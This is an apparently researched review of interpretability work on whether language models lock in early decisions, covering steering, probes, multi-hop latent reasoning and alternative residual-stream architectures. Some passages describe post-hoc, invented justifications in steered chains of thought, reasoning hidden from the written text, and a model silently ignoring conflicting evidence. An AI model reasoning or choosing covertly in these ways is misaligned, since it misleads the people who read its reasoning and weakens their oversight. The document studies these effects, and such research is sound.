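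A follow-up comes closer than any of the other experiments to letting a model reverse a decision by itself. Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that the models had written under steering, removed the last word of each, and let the models finish them without steering. In nearly 60% of cases, the models returned to the original rhyme. In those cases they followed the first line, which was still in the text, even though they had written most of the second line under a different plan.

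The result counts against lock-in, but the lines written under steering suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so little in them would have made the models keep that rhyme. A plan like Haiku's "starving rabbit" would probably be harder to reverse, because the earlier words already point to a particular ending.

Results from larger models also cast doubt on Jacopin's suggestion that commitment depends on depth. Ma and Rui found that Qwen3-32B, with 64 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 80, relied on the rhyme word and made almost no use of the line break, even though linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in both models. Gemma-3-27B has fewer layers than either, yet it was the only model tested in which changing the line break changed the rhyme. Something other than depth must explain the difference, perhaps another part of the design or training. The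 July 2026 version of Jacopin's paper presents the depth threshold only as a hypothesis, based on two models that also differ in training data and attention design.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test has to distinguish resistance to a correction from a correction that is too small to work. Suppose a wrong word scores $m$ points higher than the right one. In a neutral run, where neither word has a large lead, a correction shifts the gap between their scores by $c$ points in favour of the right word. If later layers only add the correction to what is already there, the same correction should reduce the wrong word's lead in the original run to about $m - c$. If the lead falls by clearly less than $c$, something in that run is counteracting the correction.

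Jacopin's test measured only half of this comparison. With "around" in place, "back" gained about 2.4 points for every 5 units of strength, but the test didn't measure how much "back" would have gained without "around". If that gain were also about 2.4 points, the commitment to "around" would have given it a head start but no additional resistance to being reversed.

The wrong answer should also be one the model produces on its own, despite good evidence against it in the text. If the experimenter has to plant the wrong answer, the injection should stop before the correction begins. The residual stream would still carry the planted answer forward, but later layers could remove it.

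The correction should be strong enough to determine the output in the neutral run when applied at the same layer and token. The experimenter should try it at several tokens, including the last, because correcting a token that later layers no longer read doesn't test resistance. The experiment therefore shouldn't rely on late replacements at the subject of a factual prompt.

Ma and Rui's method avoids several of these problems. They used states from real runs on matching prompts, which are less likely than artificial injections to put the model in a condition it would never reach by itself. As controls, they replaced the state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect depended on the rhyme information in the replacement. Results still varied widely between prompts. At layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the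 success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of lines, so a test on one prompt could give a very misleading estimate of how easily a model changes its answer.

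## How a decision carries over from token to token

After steering stopped, Hanna and Ameisen's models often returned to the original rhyme because the first line was still in the text. At a later token, a model can undo an earlier decision only with information that reaches that token, and transformers restrict how information moves from one token to the next.

### Why early layers never see a late conclusion

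Let $x_\ell^{(t)}$ be the residual stream at token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. Attention lets each layer read other positions, but only earlier ones, and only at its own depth:

$$x_{\ell+1}^{(t)} = F_\ell\left(x_\ell^{(1)}, \dots, x_\ell^{(t)}\right).$$

If layer 20 computes a result at one token, layers 21 and above can use it at that token and at later ones. Layers 0 to 20 can get it, even at later tokens, only through the token that the pass produces, which is the input to layer 0 at the next position. That token carries very little information, at most 18 bits with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, while the final vector has thousands of numbers.

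The key-value cache does not cause this restriction. If the software deleted the cache and ran the same text again, it would compute the same keys and values.

Every step that builds on an earlier one must happen at least one layer higher, unless the earlier result passes through a written token. So a chain of unwritten steps can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the text is. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this limit into a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it out.

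### A wrong token over three forward passes

In Gemma's wrong answer for Tampa, the first pass ends at the word "is". Suppose the stream there comes to represent Florida at layer 25, as it did Texas in the Dallas sentence, but the remaining layers don't produce its capital, Tallahassee. The program then appends "Florida", and the vectors at "is" and at every earlier token are fixed from then on.

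The second pass takes "Florida" as input, so the stream at this position represents Florida from layer 0. All 34 layers can now work on the second step, including the early ones that had no access to Florida during the first pass. They can also attend to the question again and compute that the answer is Tallahassee. But the pass has to produce the token after "Florida", which is likely to be a comma or a word like "whose". Suppose it is a comma.

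In the third pass, the stream at the comma starts again from the comma's embedding. If the second pass arrived at Tallahassee in layer 15, the third can use that result only from layer 16 onwards. Its lower layers have to recompute it from the text or run without it. The model might now write "no" or "whose" and, a few tokens later, "Tallahassee". All layers could then use that word in later passes.

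So the model can recompute the answer at every new token, with the whole question available. But every later token can also attend to "Florida" and to the vectors at "is", which the model computed while producing the wrong answer.

### When the first step finishes too late

The restriction also affects questions that a model has to answer immediately. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studies two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it works out "John Lennon" at layer 12 and only layers below 12 can retrieve his wife's name, the second step fails, even though the model can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is".

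They located the two steps with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a separate prompt and has the model describe what the vector represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite knowing both facts separately. The evidence for a delay is weaker in the other five models. In three of them the delay was about two layers or less, and in the other two the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

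A stronger test, called back-patching, copies the state at one token from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then lets the pass continue from there. This gets around the one-way flow by letting the model use its early layers again. Depending on the model and the token, back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the questions that the model had failed.

These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and some successes may come from disturbing an answer that was already close to changing. The experiment shows that the model often had the information needed to answer, but not how to choose the right layers in advance.

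Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the later layers may lack the second fact in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that combined 95% of them. The model learned the remaining 5% only as single facts. It reliably answered new two-step questions when the second fact came from the 95%, but stayed near chance when the second fact came from the 5%.

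When the model recalled a single fact, its lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for the smaller group. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, accuracy on the failing questions rose to 97% if the first fact came from the larger group and 84% if it came from the smaller one.

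The failure therefore has two causes. The architecture prevents a late result from going back to the early layers, and training determines whether the late layers can do the second step. This may also explain a result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), where fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two synthetic facts but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. Pretraining may have stored natural facts in a form that more layers can use.

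Not every multi-step question follows this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's token later, at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. They found no inversion in two-step questions, and they acknowledge that Patchscopes readings from such early layers are noisy.

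### Newer models and filler tokens

Recent large models do much better on such questions. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini also got 34% of the three-step questions right, but every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and thinks there is a small chance that some of it went undetected. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another big improvement and tentatively attributes it to looping, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once.

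Small models still struggle to follow a link and then retrieve a fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, succeeded about half the time when the fact was a birth year. This was better than other models did, but adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage.

Greenblatt got Gemini's 60% by adding filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that counting from 1 to 100 also improved arithmetic in many frontier models, though not in GLM-5.

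These gains are surprising because filler tokens don't let a late conclusion reach the early layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the tokens' content is fixed in advance, so all the extra computation happens within one forward pass over a longer text. Filler tokens give the model more positions to work on in parallel, but not a longer chain of steps. The gains suggest that the number of layers was not the only thing limiting these models. With more positions, a model might look up several candidate facts at once, or move a result to the last token more reliably.

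Repeating the question helped about as much as filler did. Repetition probably helps because the causal mask stops the model from looking ahead. At the first "Imagine", for example, the model can't see the words that follow, but at the second it can attend to the whole question.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

In a chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate results, so the early layers can use them. This can correct a wrong answer only if the reasoning still affects the final answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the final answer in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

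The researchers tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the models' states at the final colon. Their linear probe was the difference between the average state before a "yes" and the average state before a "no".

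The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, the task where written reasoning also helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, got 65% of the deduction questions right without written reasoning and 90% with it.

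Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. This often flipped correct answers, and in every combination it worked better than adding a random direction of the same length. Random directions flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if a badly disrupted model guesses between two options.

The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. A steered model justified a wrong answer about a sports sentence with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, another language model classified 47 as following logically from a false premise, 40 as not following from true premises, and 108 as having both a false premise and faulty logic. It wrongly classified the remaining 5 as sound.

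Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results in two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. On both benchmarks, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The decision read at the start matched the one read at the end in over 80% of cases, but the reasoning may have changed the decision in the others.

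Steering flipped between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a direction from an unrelated task flipped none. When steering pushed models towards a tool call, their reasoning often included a made-up justification. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judging models agreed on the category for 58 such flips, 53 of which relied on invented facts or intentions.

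Pushing models away from a tool call more often made their reasoning long and hesitant, and in GLM the reasoning often went back and forth between the two options before flipping. So rationalisation was common, but it depended on the direction of the push.

In both studies, the steering continued while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues point out that their vector was still active at the tokens of the final answer, where it could have biased the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. Reasoning also gives the vector many more tokens to act on, which may explain why a push towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark when it reasoned first, but only 29% when it didn't. The researchers would have to change the early state at the last prompt token and then stop steering to find out whether that state alone is enough to determine the decision.

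### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got very different results. The probe's AUC was considerably lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of thought that lead to good answers, makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning.

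The steering method may also explain the near absence of flips. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering tests because they thought this design needed a different technique. When they probed it, they could also predict its tool decisions before the reasoning, but these early decisions agreed less with the final ones than in the other two models. The near absence of flips therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS starts without an answer, though it does show that results from small instruction-tuned models may not carry over to other designs.

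Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, provide clearer evidence that a decision can form during reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the conversation text reached 0.631, and the two figures lie within each other's margin of error, so the activations showed little sign of a decision beyond what the text alone could predict. After the reasoning, the probe AUC was 0.976.

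In a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the same probe method gave 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with a text-only figure of 0.621. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because the fine-tuned model had to output its decision as the very next token, so the decision should have been easy to read from its state. Similarly, the probe at the end of the reasoning may partly pick up the conclusion the model has just written.

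Mendi and Bent therefore also changed the reasoning itself. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. But when they kept the first half of the original reasoning, decisions moved back towards those made with the full reasoning. Mendi and Bent describe the influence of the content as modest but reliable.

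The results are consistent if probes can read an answer early mainly when the model could have given it without reasoning. Small models can spot most anachronisms immediately. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B told the assistant to speak in nearly every conversation, including 99% of those where the assistant should have stayed silent, so its reasoning could not merely have justified a good answer it already had. The weaker probe results on logical deduction also fit this explanation.

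### Why a readable answer need not be binding

A probe can predict the final answer perfectly even if contrary evidence would easily change that answer. Suppose the right answer starts 2 points ahead and ordinary reasoning shifts this lead by no more than 1 point, so the starting lead predicts the final answer every time. Reasoning that shifted the lead by 3 points the other way would overturn the answer, but ordinary runs may never contain such reasoning. High predictability is a form of settling across tokens, but testing for lock-in requires giving the model contrary evidence.

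Cox and colleagues supplied such evidence. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the chain of thought with one that contained small errors and implied the opposite answer without stating it. In a separate test, they replaced it with an ellipsis. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
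|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 0.961 | 10% | 42% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 10% | 36% |

On the anachronism task, the probe separated the final answers perfectly, yet misleading reasoning made all five models change more than half of their answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models form them before reasoning but can still abandon them. The probe worked equally well on the questions about social acceptability, but those answers were much harder to overturn, so we can infer little from a high AUC about how firmly a model will hold an answer.

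They also take the low figures for removed reasoning as evidence that the model had the answer from the start. But after the ellipsis, the prompt continued with "So the best answer is:", and the model could have worked out the answer at those tokens. That would more easily explain why removing the reasoning changed few answers on logical deduction, even though the probes were weak there. The test shows that the model didn't need the reasoning, but it doesn't show when the model found the answer.

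The probe may also detect something other than a decision. At the end of a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the state probably represents that something is out of place. A probe could use this to predict the answer "yes" even if the model hadn't yet decided on it. Cox and colleagues think their probes found such general concepts, since the words closest to the probe directions included "impossible". A comparison with a text-only classifier, as in *Why2Speak*, would help show how much of the AUC comes from the question itself.

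A model can also choose between answers without showing it in the text. *Hidden Commitment* gave Qwen 0.8B two documents that supported incompatible answers. The model could process the disagreement and still answer from only one document, even when the prompt asked it to point out conflicts. The sign of the residual stream's projection onto one direction tracked which document the model used, and steering along this direction changed the choice. Reading the choice this way also worked in Gemma 3 1B.

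That choice was readable and had a causal effect, but steering could reverse it. Getting the model to mention the conflict was harder. The signal for disclosure was weaker, appeared in later layers and responded only partly to steering. This matters for correction because a reader who sees a one-sided answer has no reason to object. Later tokens could still attend to the other document, but nothing prompts the model to reconsider.

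### Steering before and after the decisive word

An answer may become harder to change once the model has written part of it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this in Llama-3.2 3B. At each token of a chain of thought, they had the model complete the text many times from alternative tokens, and estimated the probability of each final answer from how often the model reached it. They also steered the model towards a chosen answer from each token onwards and measured how much more often it reached that answer.

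In one question, a book makes a 10% profit when sold for 27.50, and the model had to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The model correctly calculated a cost price of 25.00, which means a profit of 3%. But it then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered "3% loss". Before the word "loss", the model could still reach the right answer, and steering towards it was fairly successful. At that word, the probability of the right answer dropped sharply, and the success rate of steering fell to nearly zero.

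Across the tokens of this example, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would reach the right answer without steering (correlation 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale). This shows only that the model was easier to steer towards an answer that was still likely, but Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is uncertain. They studied only four questions, all chosen because the model was uncertain about them, so the result is promising but doesn't establish a general rule.

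The example still comes close to lock-in, because the wrong answer persisted even though the text already gave a cost price below the selling price, which was good evidence against a loss. It also shows that such a commitment can begin outside the network. The program chose "loss" by sampling from the model's probabilities, and a different choice at that token would have made the right answer much more likely.

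Another of their experiments suggests that much of the commitment was in the written text. On ten questions, they trained linear probes to predict the probabilities of the final answers from Llama's activations at each token, then did the same with the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text. Llama's activations gave better predictions, with an error of 0.11 against 0.19 at layer 8. But always betting on the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, so most of what the probes could predict was available to a model that had only read the text.

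## What changes when the architecture changes

Researchers have built models that remove most of a standard transformer's constraints, usually to train deeper networks or predict text better. They therefore report accuracy and loss, but rarely report whether a model reverses its early answers more easily. The closest tests of correction come from very small models that run the same layers repeatedly.

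### Limiting the growth of the residual stream

The simplest change is LayerNorm Scaling, proposed by Sun and colleagues. It multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so a late layer writes a smaller update unless it learns larger weights. The stream then grows more slowly, but late layers don't necessarily gain influence. In the idealised case of perpendicular updates, the 80th layer of an ordinary model turns the stream by about 6 degrees. If each update shrinks in proportion to the layer's input, the 80th layer of the scaled model turns the stream by less than 3 degrees, because its update has shrunk more than the stream has. This may be why Kapl and colleagues found that scaled models relied less on their late layers. *LayerRoPE* reports that scaled models got worse beyond 96 layers, well before ordinary pre-norm models did.

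The normalised transformer, nGPT, goes further and resets the stream to length 1 after every addition. As Franke and colleagues write it, the rule is

$$x \leftarrow \text{norm}\big((1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,u\big),$$

where $u$ is the layer's normalised output and $\alpha$ is learned. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a perpendicular update turns the stream by 14 degrees at any depth. A single update pointing straight at answer B can overturn a lead for answer A of up to a quarter of the stream's length. In an ordinary stream with unit updates, that limit falls to about 11% by the 80th layer. The correction still has to outweigh the lead, but the lead can't keep growing as more layers add to it.

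Franke and colleagues replaced the exact normalisation with constant factors that take less compute. Their models needed up to 40% less training than a standard design to reach a given loss, but they did not test whether late layers overturned more early answers.

The norm-agnostic networks of Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's length and direction separately. Each layer removes the part of its update that points along the stream, rescales the rest to a standard length, and multiplies it by a learned scale $\alpha_\ell$ and a gate $m_\ell$ between 0 and 1. The layer therefore turns the stream by $\arctan(\alpha_\ell m_\ell)$ whatever the stream's length. In an 18-layer model, this design made the stream about 120 times shorter than in the ordinary version, and the average turn was nearly the same at every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, rose from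 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40.

This gives late layers more influence but removes one way to make corrections. Removing the part of an update that lies along the stream also removes any part that points directly against it, and Csordás and colleagues interpret that kind of update as erasing. The stored length also can only grow, and it determines how sharply the final probabilities favour the leading token. A late layer that computes evidence against the leading answer can therefore lower the model's confidence only by turning the stream towards other answers.

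Post-norm also keeps late layers influential, but *SiameseNorm* (2026) explains that post-norm's repeated normalisation can make training signals vanish or explode in deep networks. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, post-norm training failed at 192 layers and above.

### Letting a layer choose what it reads

Attention Residuals, the design in Kimi K3, replace the running sum with a weighted average of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $\ell$ as

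$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)\big).$$

Here $v_0$ is the token's initial vector, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and $q_\ell$ is a vector that layer $\ell$ learns in training. Suppose a wrong output and one other output both score 0, so each gets half the weight. If a later layer's output scores 3, it gets 91% of the weight and the wrong output gets less than 5%. In an ordinary stream, the wrong output would remain at full strength.

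With this change, a layer no longer has to read everything written before it. But the vector $q_\ell$ is the same for every input, so a layer can't use a conflict between earlier outputs to select which one gets less weight. Any weight a correction receives has to come from its own content.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the full version must keep every earlier output in memory. Large models therefore often group the outputs into blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose blocks each span four transformer layers. Within a block, outputs still add up as usual. Later blocks can read only the total, so they can't drop one wrong output without dropping the rest of its block. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the design also leaves attention between tokens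 unchanged. The design therefore doesn't reduce the influence of a wrong word already in the text.

There seems to be no published test of whether such models reverse early answers more readily. Kimi K3's open weights would allow one.

Hyper-connections instead give each token several parallel residual streams. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams at one token, a layer $F$ updates them as follows:

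$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}} X_\ell + (H^{\text{post}})^\top F(H^{\text{pre}} X_\ell).$$

The three learned matrices determine how the streams mix, which streams the layer writes to and which it reads. DeepSeek-V4-Flash requires the entries of the mixing matrix, $H^{\text{res}}$, to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one. Mixing can therefore move content between streams but can't change the sum of the streams. An early error stays in that sum, just as it would stay in a single stream, but a later layer can read mainly from streams that contain little of it.

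*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how DeepSeek's model uses this freedom. A typical part of a layer effectively used about two of the four streams. Layers in the first half of the network read mostly from two streams, and layers in the second half read mostly from the other two. This split could shield late layers from an early error or hide evidence they need.

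The streams exchanged little in the second half. When Zhao and colleagues switched off all mixing there, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they switched it off in the first half. But replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so the model hardly adapts its mixing to the text. They did not test how mixing affects correction.

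Smaller models make even less use of the extra streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that one stream often dominated and the model behaved much like a single-stream model. An architecture can therefore allow more flexible correction that the trained model makes little use of.

### An erasable stream and an append-only one

Ledger Residuals separate working notes from the answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave each token a scratch stream $D$, which layers can erase, and a commitment stream $C$, to which they can only add. By the end of training, the model computes its output from $C$ alone. Each attention or MLP part reads mostly from $D$, computes a result $y_\ell$ and updates the streams:

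$$D_\ell = D_{\ell-1} - \beta^e_\ell \odot (k_\ell^\top D_{\ell-1})\,k_\ell + \beta^w_\ell \odot g(y_\ell), \qquad C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

The gates $\beta^e_\ell$ and $\beta^w_\ell$ control erasing and writing, and $c_\ell$ controls how much of the scratch stream the model commits. The maps $g$ and $P$ are learned. If the erase gate is fully open and $k_\ell$ has length 1, the layer removes everything that lies along $k_\ell$, whatever amount earlier layers have written there. In an ordinary stream, a layer would have to compute how much to subtract.

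Vemula built this design to study massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that become far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. One theory is that models create them because a single stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. If so, they should not appear in a stream that holds only the answer.

The outliers did not disappear in models with 160 and 290 million parameters. In the larger model's commitment stream, the largest entry was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model. It was also 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. Making the penalty on frequent commitment six times stronger made the outlier more persistent and raised the first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model needs this feature and rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer from.

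That conclusion is uncertain. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the outlier was only 1.01 times as large at the first token as on average, so the new design had hardly any concentration on that token to rebuild. Vemula trained only one model per setting, and the larger models predicted text worse than the smaller ones, with a perplexity of about 56 compared with 41.

The experiment did not test whether the models corrected wrong answers. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as the standard model did, but that doesn't measure how often the erase gate removed a mistaken guess. The design may help before the model commits to an answer, since the commit gates start out mostly closed in early layers and open in later ones. But once a wrong answer is in $C$, the model can't erase it, and later layers have to outweigh it, as in an ordinary transformer.

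### Sending late results back through the layers

A looped model feeds the result of each pass through its layers into the next pass, so information computed in the late layers can reach the early layers before the model outputs a token.

Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, tested what happens when such a model doesn't carry its whole stream forward. Their task was Rule 30, a simple but chaotic rule that computes each row of black and white cells from the row before. Each pass had to produce the next row of 64 cells. The only change they made to one group of models was a fixed factor $\gamma$ on the old state:

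$$x \leftarrow \gamma x + \Delta(x).$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is what the layers add, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary stream. All the models trained on 1 to 12 passes.

| Share of the stream kept per pass | Rows fully right after 60 passes | Passes needed to halve a small error | Recovery after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 39 | 8% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 6 | 52% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 1 | 82% |

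To damage a run, they rotated the state at every cell by about 34 degrees on the sixth pass, then looked at the runs in which this caused errors. They counted a run as recovered if the model soon applied the rule correctly for five consecutive passes, even though it was continuing from a wrong row. It did not have to return to the correct row, because under Rule 30 a wrong row can never turn into the correct one.

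This is the best evidence that carrying the whole stream forward makes errors persist, because the models had the same number of parameters and differed only in $\gamma$. If the layers ignore a small error, keeping 90% of the stream on each pass shrinks the error to 53% of its original size after six passes. The measured shrinkage at 90% was close to this, so the layers contributed almost nothing to it. But small corrections would fade at the same rate, so a decaying stream has less inertia and more absorption.

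The benefit had limits. When Kavuncu and Hafez turned the state by 57 degrees instead, fewer than 1% of the damaged runs recovered in the models that kept 90%. Decay also did not help models recall earlier rows, and keeping only 50% made recall worse. These models had about 50,000 parameters, and their repeated layers could apply the same rule at every pass, so the result may not carry over to a large transformer whose layers do different things.

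Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied how looped models' own errors affected their later steps. Each model followed a list of relations from a starting entity in a graph, such as from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The models were trained on paths of up to 11 steps. The researchers then tested one model on 64 paths of 19 steps and 64 of 29 steps. No run returned to the right path for good after its first wrong intermediate answer, although the model later gave some isolated correct answers.

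More passes alone probably could not have repaired these errors. In this task, following the same relation from two different entities always leads to two different entities, so a model that takes one wrong step and follows every later relation correctly still ends up wrong. It would have to redo the failed step. But the model kept its current entity at a single token and overwrote it at each step, so it had no obvious earlier result to return to.

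A second looped model kept the earlier entities at separate tokens but could no longer use them. Five passes after the model had computed an entity, the logit lens still identified it in 97% of cases. But when Liang and colleagues copied that older state to a later position, the probability of the correct next entity peaked at 4%, compared with 65% when they copied a fresh state. Adding one fixed direction to the old state raised the probability to 70%.

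Looped language models also partly undo changes imposed on their state. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), replacing a state in only the second loop had a limited effect, because later loops recomputed the content from the text and partly restored the original answer. Repeating the edit in every loop prevented this. Where the repeated edit worked, the original answer fell from first place to a median rank of 294. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that noise grew in models that only carried their state forward and shrank in models that reread the input in each loop.

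Extra loops can also spoil a good answer. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) examined updates that initially pointed in a helpful direction but made predictions worse. In 72 to 83% of the selected failures, applying only a quarter of the update improved the prediction. Those updates were too large, which is the opposite of inertia.

Training also matters. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) studied models that were right after loop 32 and wrong after loop 33. Six models trained on the results for every prefix of the input, rather than on only the final result, made no such errors at loop 33.

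### Revising tokens in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masks. At each step, it predicts a word for every masked position at once and fills in some of them, rather than writing from left to right. Attention runs in both directions, so the internal vectors at "Florida" can change when "Tallahassee" appears later in the sentence.

The word itself usually stays, however. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the decoder fills only positions that are still masked. To revise "Florida", it would have to mask the word again or overwrite it. Ordinary training also gives the model little practice at spotting such mistakes, because it hides some words of a real text, leaves the others unchanged, and scores the model only on the hidden ones.

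Rulli and colleagues also found absorption in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. Using probes, they could estimate from the residual stream what share of the text the model had already filled in. They shifted this signal at every token, towards an earlier or later stage of writing. In layer 29 of LLaDA, one of its last layers, the model became more confident when the signal was shifted later and less confident when it was shifted earlier. Shifts in early layers mostly had no more effect than random changes of the same size.

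To find out why, they shifted the signal at layer 6 and followed the probe readings through the remaining layers. By the final layers, the readings nearly matched those of an undisturbed run, except after the most extreme shifts. The later layers could probably recompute the right value because the states still encoded which positions held masks. So absorption doesn't require a causal mask or left-to-right generation. But the signal concerned progress through the text, and the experiment didn't test whether later layers also restore a wrong answer.

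### Layer importance in state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. This memory can in principle drop a wrong word, whereas a transformer's cache keeps that word's keys and values. But the model can't look up the original question again if the memory has lost part of it.

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of a layer's importance. Necessity is how much skipping the layer raises the model's error. Plasticity is how much fine-tuning changes the layer's weights. In every transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the most necessary layers came early and the most plastic ones late. In the Mamba models, the most necessary and most plastic layers tended to overlap. The rank correlation between the two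 measures was close to zero in the two largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the contrast may not hold at larger sizes.

When a transformer was fine-tuned on one task and then another, it forgot more of the first task if the training changed its most plastic layers rather than its least plastic ones. The Mamba-style models showed no clear difference. Late transformer layers are therefore easy to retrain, but retraining changes the weights, so this result doesn't show whether those layers can overturn an early answer during a run.

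Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream, yet they don't show the transformers' split between necessary early layers and plastic late ones. Zamba2-2.7B, which combines attention and Mamba layers, showed a similar contrast within one network. Its attention layers made up 17% of the total and accounted for 36% of the change from fine-tuning, but only 10% of the necessity. The split therefore seems to depend more on what the layers compute than on the addition of their outputs.

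## Correction through feedback in the text

Suppose a user replies to Gemma's wrong answer for Tampa with "Florida is the state, but I asked for its capital." The program appends these words to the conversation and runs the new tokens through the model. Each token passes through all 34 layers and can attend to the question, the earlier answer and the feedback before it. The model then writes a new reply, computing each token with a full pass through the layers that can attend to the feedback.

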